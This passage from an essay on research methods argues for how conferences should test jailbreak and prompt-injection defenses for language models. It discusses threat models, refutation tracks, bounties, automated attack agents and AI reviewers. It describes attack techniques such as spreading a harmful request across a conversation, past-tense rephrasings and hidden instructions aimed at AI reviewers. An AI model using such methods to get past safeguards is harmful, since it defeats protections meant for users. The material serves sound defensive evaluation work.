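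*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI assistants that use tools, contains a partial record of this kind. It reports a 0% attack success rate (ASR) under adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. It also describes trying an automated attack called AutoDojo on a third benchmark and leaving it out of the adaptive tests because it provided "little additional attack pressure" beyond the original attacks. The paper says this finding applies only to the attack and model tested. Disclosing the attempt is good, but the paper gives no figure for it, and readers can't tell whether the attack was poor, wrongly set up or stopped by the defense. A full log would include the run, its settings and the same attack's result on the undefended model.

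The International Conference on Program Comprehension, a software engineering meeting, already does something similar. In its 2027 call for replications and negative results, it invites authors who have published a working solution to write up the attempts that failed before it.

Authors can still exaggerate their hours or fill a log with attacks they expected to fail. Saved outputs make it harder to invent runs. Reviewers can also test the attack by asking the authors to run it on a copy of the defense with a known hole. If the attack misses that hole, its failure against the real defense is little evidence that the defense works.

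### Credit for narrow claims

A claim to stop jailbreaks in general is hard to refute because it doesn't define failure. Carlini made this complaint about InstaHide, a privacy method whose designers called it private without defining the word, so nobody could ever write a paper claiming to break it. The 2019 guide similarly argues that without a threat model, a defense's claims are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

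Reviewers could instead ask authors to state in one sentence the attacker's access, knowledge and query budget, and the failure rate they expect. Reviewers would then judge whether the evidence supports that claim, without penalizing it for being narrow. Anyone claiming to break the defense would also have to stay within the stated limits. Carlini and colleagues regard a successful attack outside the stated threat model as useful research, but not as a break of the defense.

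Rando and colleagues suggest that authors also state the purpose of their work. A paper about a real vulnerability should matter to people who run systems, while a paper meant to advance scientific understanding needs a well-defined problem. A defense against 20-token suffixes could therefore be good science even if no deployer would use it.

The evidence that narrow claims last longer is thin and comes mainly from two modest ICLR 2018 papers whose defenses held up. Authors could also abuse the rule by drawing a threat model around the attacks they have already beaten. Carlini's 2018 advice partly addresses this by letting a threat model limit what attackers have, but not which approach they take. A limit of 100 queries is acceptable if a deployer could enforce it, but a limit of ten steps of gradient descent is not, because any realistic attacker who can run ten steps can also run 1,000.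 Reviewers still have to decide whether anyone faces the attacker described.

They would also have to stop a comparison that punishes careful authors. Suppose a new defense stops 90% of a fixed set of attacks, while an older one stopped 10% of adaptive attacks. The older defense may look worse only because it was tested more rigorously. In 2018, Carlini called this kind of comparison unfair and said it was the most common one in the literature.

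### A track for refutations

The largest machine learning conferences have no way to attach a correction to a paper they have accepted or to make its authors withdraw it, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Critics instead post on social media or publish where few people look. One peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples has 2% as many citations as the original.

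In a NeurIPS position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that the main conferences peer-review critiques of published papers. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim, helps correct the record and matters to the field. The conference would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, and the original authors could take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is more practical than catching every error before publication, because reviewers have only a few weeks and exposing a deep flaw often takes longer.

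Critics can be wrong too. Researchers announced that Ensemble Everything Everywhere, an image defense, was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a track for critiques could attract petty complaints or organized campaigns against well-known authors. As safeguards, they propose strict standards, several rounds of exchange and a right of reply. A formal exchange with deadlines might also have shortened the dispute over SABRE.

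For jailbreak defenses, the harder problem is the requirement that a critique be significant, which Schaeffer and colleagues would judge partly by the criticized paper's influence. Carlini and colleagues observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers typically don't consider breaking a single defense a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight or more at once. If reviewers for a critique track took the same view, most defenses would go unexamined. A one-page format for verified breaks, linked to the original paper but not counted as a full publication, would suit this work better.

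No major machine learning conference seems to have adopted the proposal by December 2026. The closest equivalent is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which grew out of a challenge begun at ICLR in 2018. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* presents the track as an experiment. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a post announcing it, promises that careful failures to reproduce a result will count as much as confirmations. But papers must first be accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and they don't appear in the conference proceedings. They must also concern work published since 2025 in leading machine learning conferences and journals. That rules out a critique of the original Circuit Breakers paper, from 2024, and apparently one of JBShield, which appeared at a security conference.

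NeurIPS publishes papers from its Evaluations and Datasets track in the proceedings. It invites negative results and "reproduction, auditing, and stress-testing of prior evaluations", and papers need not outperform earlier work. A paper attacking several published defenses would fit. However, the track's call does not describe linking a critique to the paper it criticizes or giving the criticized authors a role in the review. ICLR's call for 2027 mentions no refutations track.

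### Contests and bounties

A conference could also pay for verified breaks of the defenses it accepts. It would host each defense unchanged for a fixed period, let entrants attack it under the paper's threat model, and publish the number of failed attempts along with the successes.

In earlier contests, such as those run by Nasr and colleagues and by Anthropic, outsiders found failures that automated tests missed. Contestants can also write automated attackers. In the Security Arena contest behind Jain and colleagues' benchmark, participants submitted both attackers and defenders, which lets organizers test one team's defense against other teams' attacks. Conferences already have a place for such contests. In its 2026 call for competitions, NeurIPS welcomes proposals for evaluating language models and agents, and organizers can submit their analysis to the Evaluations and Datasets track.

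A defense might survive a contest because it is strong or because nobody tried seriously to break it. Entrants will prefer famous targets and prizes that are easy to win, so some defenses will get much more scrutiny than others. Organizers could reduce this problem by assigning paid testers at random and giving every defense the same number of hours. Testing 50 requests for up to half an hour each takes at most 25 hours, or $2,500 per defense at an assumed $100 an hour. Organizers could also run an open bounty, and any success in it would still count as a break.

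### Bounded problems and the full problem

All these practices would work better if researchers agreed on what an attack may do and when it has succeeded. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues propose that many papers study smaller problems where such agreement is possible. For example, researchers could test whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than it can judge harmfulness in general. They could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Because they chose that input, they know a successful attack exists, and they can recognize one without a judge.

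Schwinn and colleagues want shared leaderboards for well-defined problems, and want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code. Rando and colleagues also favor well-defined problems for scientific work, because researchers can properly measure progress and build on each other's results only when problems are well defined.

The opposing view, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss at length, is that users face attackers with no such limits. A real attacker has to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model, and may attack the system in a way that no small problem includes. Image defenses that resisted tiny pixel changes could still fail when someone changed the colors or added a printed patch. Researchers later found that they could jailbreak most leading language models at the time by putting a harmful request in the past tense. People discovered this weakness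 without automated search, and nobody working only on suffixes would have found it.

Bounded tests, which limit what the attacker can do, can still show that a defense is weak, but they can't show that it would withstand an unrestricted attacker. If an attacker who may add only 20 tokens succeeds on 40% of requests, an attacker who may write anything can succeed on at least the same 40%. Reviewers could reasonably require a defense to pass a bounded test before anyone pays for an unrestricted one, as long as researchers don't present the pass as evidence that users are safe.

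One argument for studying small problems was that re-testing language model defenses would be too expensive. Researchers had broken more than 50 image defenses, but in 2025 Schwinn and colleagues predicted that they were unlikely to break language model defenses in large numbers, because the models cost so much to run and the attacks were so inefficient. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language model defenses.

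### Agents that attack defenses

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Carlini and colleagues tested this with *AutoAdvExBench*, using 51 implementations of image defenses from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They gave a language model agent each defense's code and 1,000 images to alter. The agent had to run the defense, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then a multi-step one. An attack succeeded if it at least halved the defense's accuracy.

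The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defenses running, got usable gradients from 22, and broke 11, or about 21%. It also broke 13 of the 24 course versions. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the course versions, 18 (75%), but only 6 of the research defenses. Depending on the model, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense.

Many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with how robust the defenses were. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. A conference that used such an agent would have to record cases like this as "no result." Otherwise, authors could make a defense look strong by writing it in obsolete code.

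The 21% score is a poor guide to what agents can do now, because these models date from early 2025 and no newer scores seem to have been published. *Claudini* (2026) showed that research agents now devise new attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt injection benchmarks.

If testing a defense costs a few dollars, authors can hardly say they couldn't afford it. Testing language model defenses would cost more, but even at $330, the price of one run of the UK institute's attack, testing 300 submissions would cost about $100,000. A conference could spend less by testing only the papers it was otherwise ready to accept. Cheap attacks also remove much of the excuse that authors lacked the skill to test their defenses.

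Automated attackers don't remove the incentive to stop at a favorable result. Suppose an agent breaks a certain kind of weak defense 80% of the time, and researchers keep changing details of the defense and rerunning the agent. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions survives is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The researchers could then report in good faith that a strong automated attacker failed. *Claudini* warns of a similar problem with benchmarks, some of which lose their meaning once agents can optimize against them directly.

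Authors should use agents freely while they build a defense, but the result that counts should come from an attack that someone else runs after the authors freeze the code. The conference should also change the agent each year.

### AI as a reviewer

Conferences are also turning to AI because they have too few people to read the papers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports that TMLR used to take about 60 days to receive 500 submissions and now takes 19. NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews. *AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026* (Wang, 2026), a workshop announcement, states that program chairs already use the models to sort submissions and help with final assessments.

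Jessica distinguishes between two uses of AI reviewers. The first, checking for fake citations, plagiarism or missing code, is relatively uncontroversial. The second is scoring papers on signs of good science, such as robustness checks or statistical significance. Jessica objects to using these scores as a filter, because no small set of detectable signs separates good research from bad, and authors will start to produce whatever signs help their papers pass.

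A program that checked whether a paper contained an adaptive attack would have passed most of the 13 image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Authors could also hide instructions for an AI reviewer in a submission, which would be a prompt injection.

Jessica concludes that the people who build automated review tools should state what they assume each check reveals, so that others can dispute it. Conferences needn't wait for a check that nobody can game, because any automated rule that directs reviewers' attention can be gamed. For defense papers, the safest assumptions concern arithmetic and code. An AI reviewer can recompute the attack success rate from the saved answers and confirm that an attack works on the undefended model. Faking a good result is harder when the reviewer runs the experiment than when it reads a description, but running the experiment doesn't establish that the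 authors chose the right attacks.

### One submission through a combined procedure

Suppose some researchers submit a paper on a filter that reads each message before a chatbot answers it. They tested the filter on 200 harmful requests using seven published attacks, trying each attack once per request, and report that the average attack success rate fell from 58% to 1%. Their abstract claims that the filter "prevents jailbreaks."

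The reviewers ask which jailbreaks the claim covers and who is attempting them. The authors first propose an attacker who uses published methods. The reviewers reject this because it limits the attacker's methods rather than their resources. The authors settle on a user who knows how the filter works, can only chat, and has 100 attempts per request.

An AI reviewer uses the code to recompute the reported figures and finds that they match. It also notices that one of the seven attacks succeeds on only 4% of requests even without the filter, and the human reviewers ask why. The authors discover a faulty chat template. Once they fix it, that attack succeeds on 46% of requests without the filter and 7% with it, which raises the average success rate across all seven attacks to 64% without the filter and 2% with it.

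The authors' log lists 30 hours of work on attacks, all of them single messages. A reviewer points out that the filter checks each message separately and asks whether anyone has tried spreading a request over a conversation. Nobody has, so the authors spend two weeks on such an attack, and it succeeds on 44 of the 200 requests within 100 attempts. To check that the attack can find a known weakness, the reviewers send back a copy of the filter that they have altered to ignore one style of writing. It exploits that weakness on 46 of 50 requests.

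The authors freeze their code, and the conference uses an agent to run one outside attack against it. The agent succeeds on 54 requests, including 18 that the authors' own attack had missed.

| Test | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Seven published attacks, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
| The same attacks, after the repair | 64% | 2% |
| Authors' adaptive attack, 100 attempts | 94% | 22% |
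| Authors' attack or the agent's | 96% | 31% |

The authors had compared their new filter's 1% attack success rate with an older defense's published 35%, which came from an adaptive attack. The reviewers ask them to attack both defenses equally hard. The older defense now fails on 76 requests and the new filter on 62. Only the older defense fails on 40 of these requests, and only the new filter fails on 26. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the authors withdraw the claim that theirs is better. They also add the refusal rate on 6,000 ordinary requests, which a deployer would need.

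The filter stops about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, not the 98% reported in the first draft. The reviewers accept the paper with the lower figure in its abstract, and the conference publishes the log and the frozen code alongside the paper.

Four months later, a contest entrant spends 11 hours on the filter and raises the number of lost requests to 96. The conference checks the result and links it to the paper. The next team to propose a filter finds both numbers on the same page, downloads the entrant's attack, and must first run it on their own defense.
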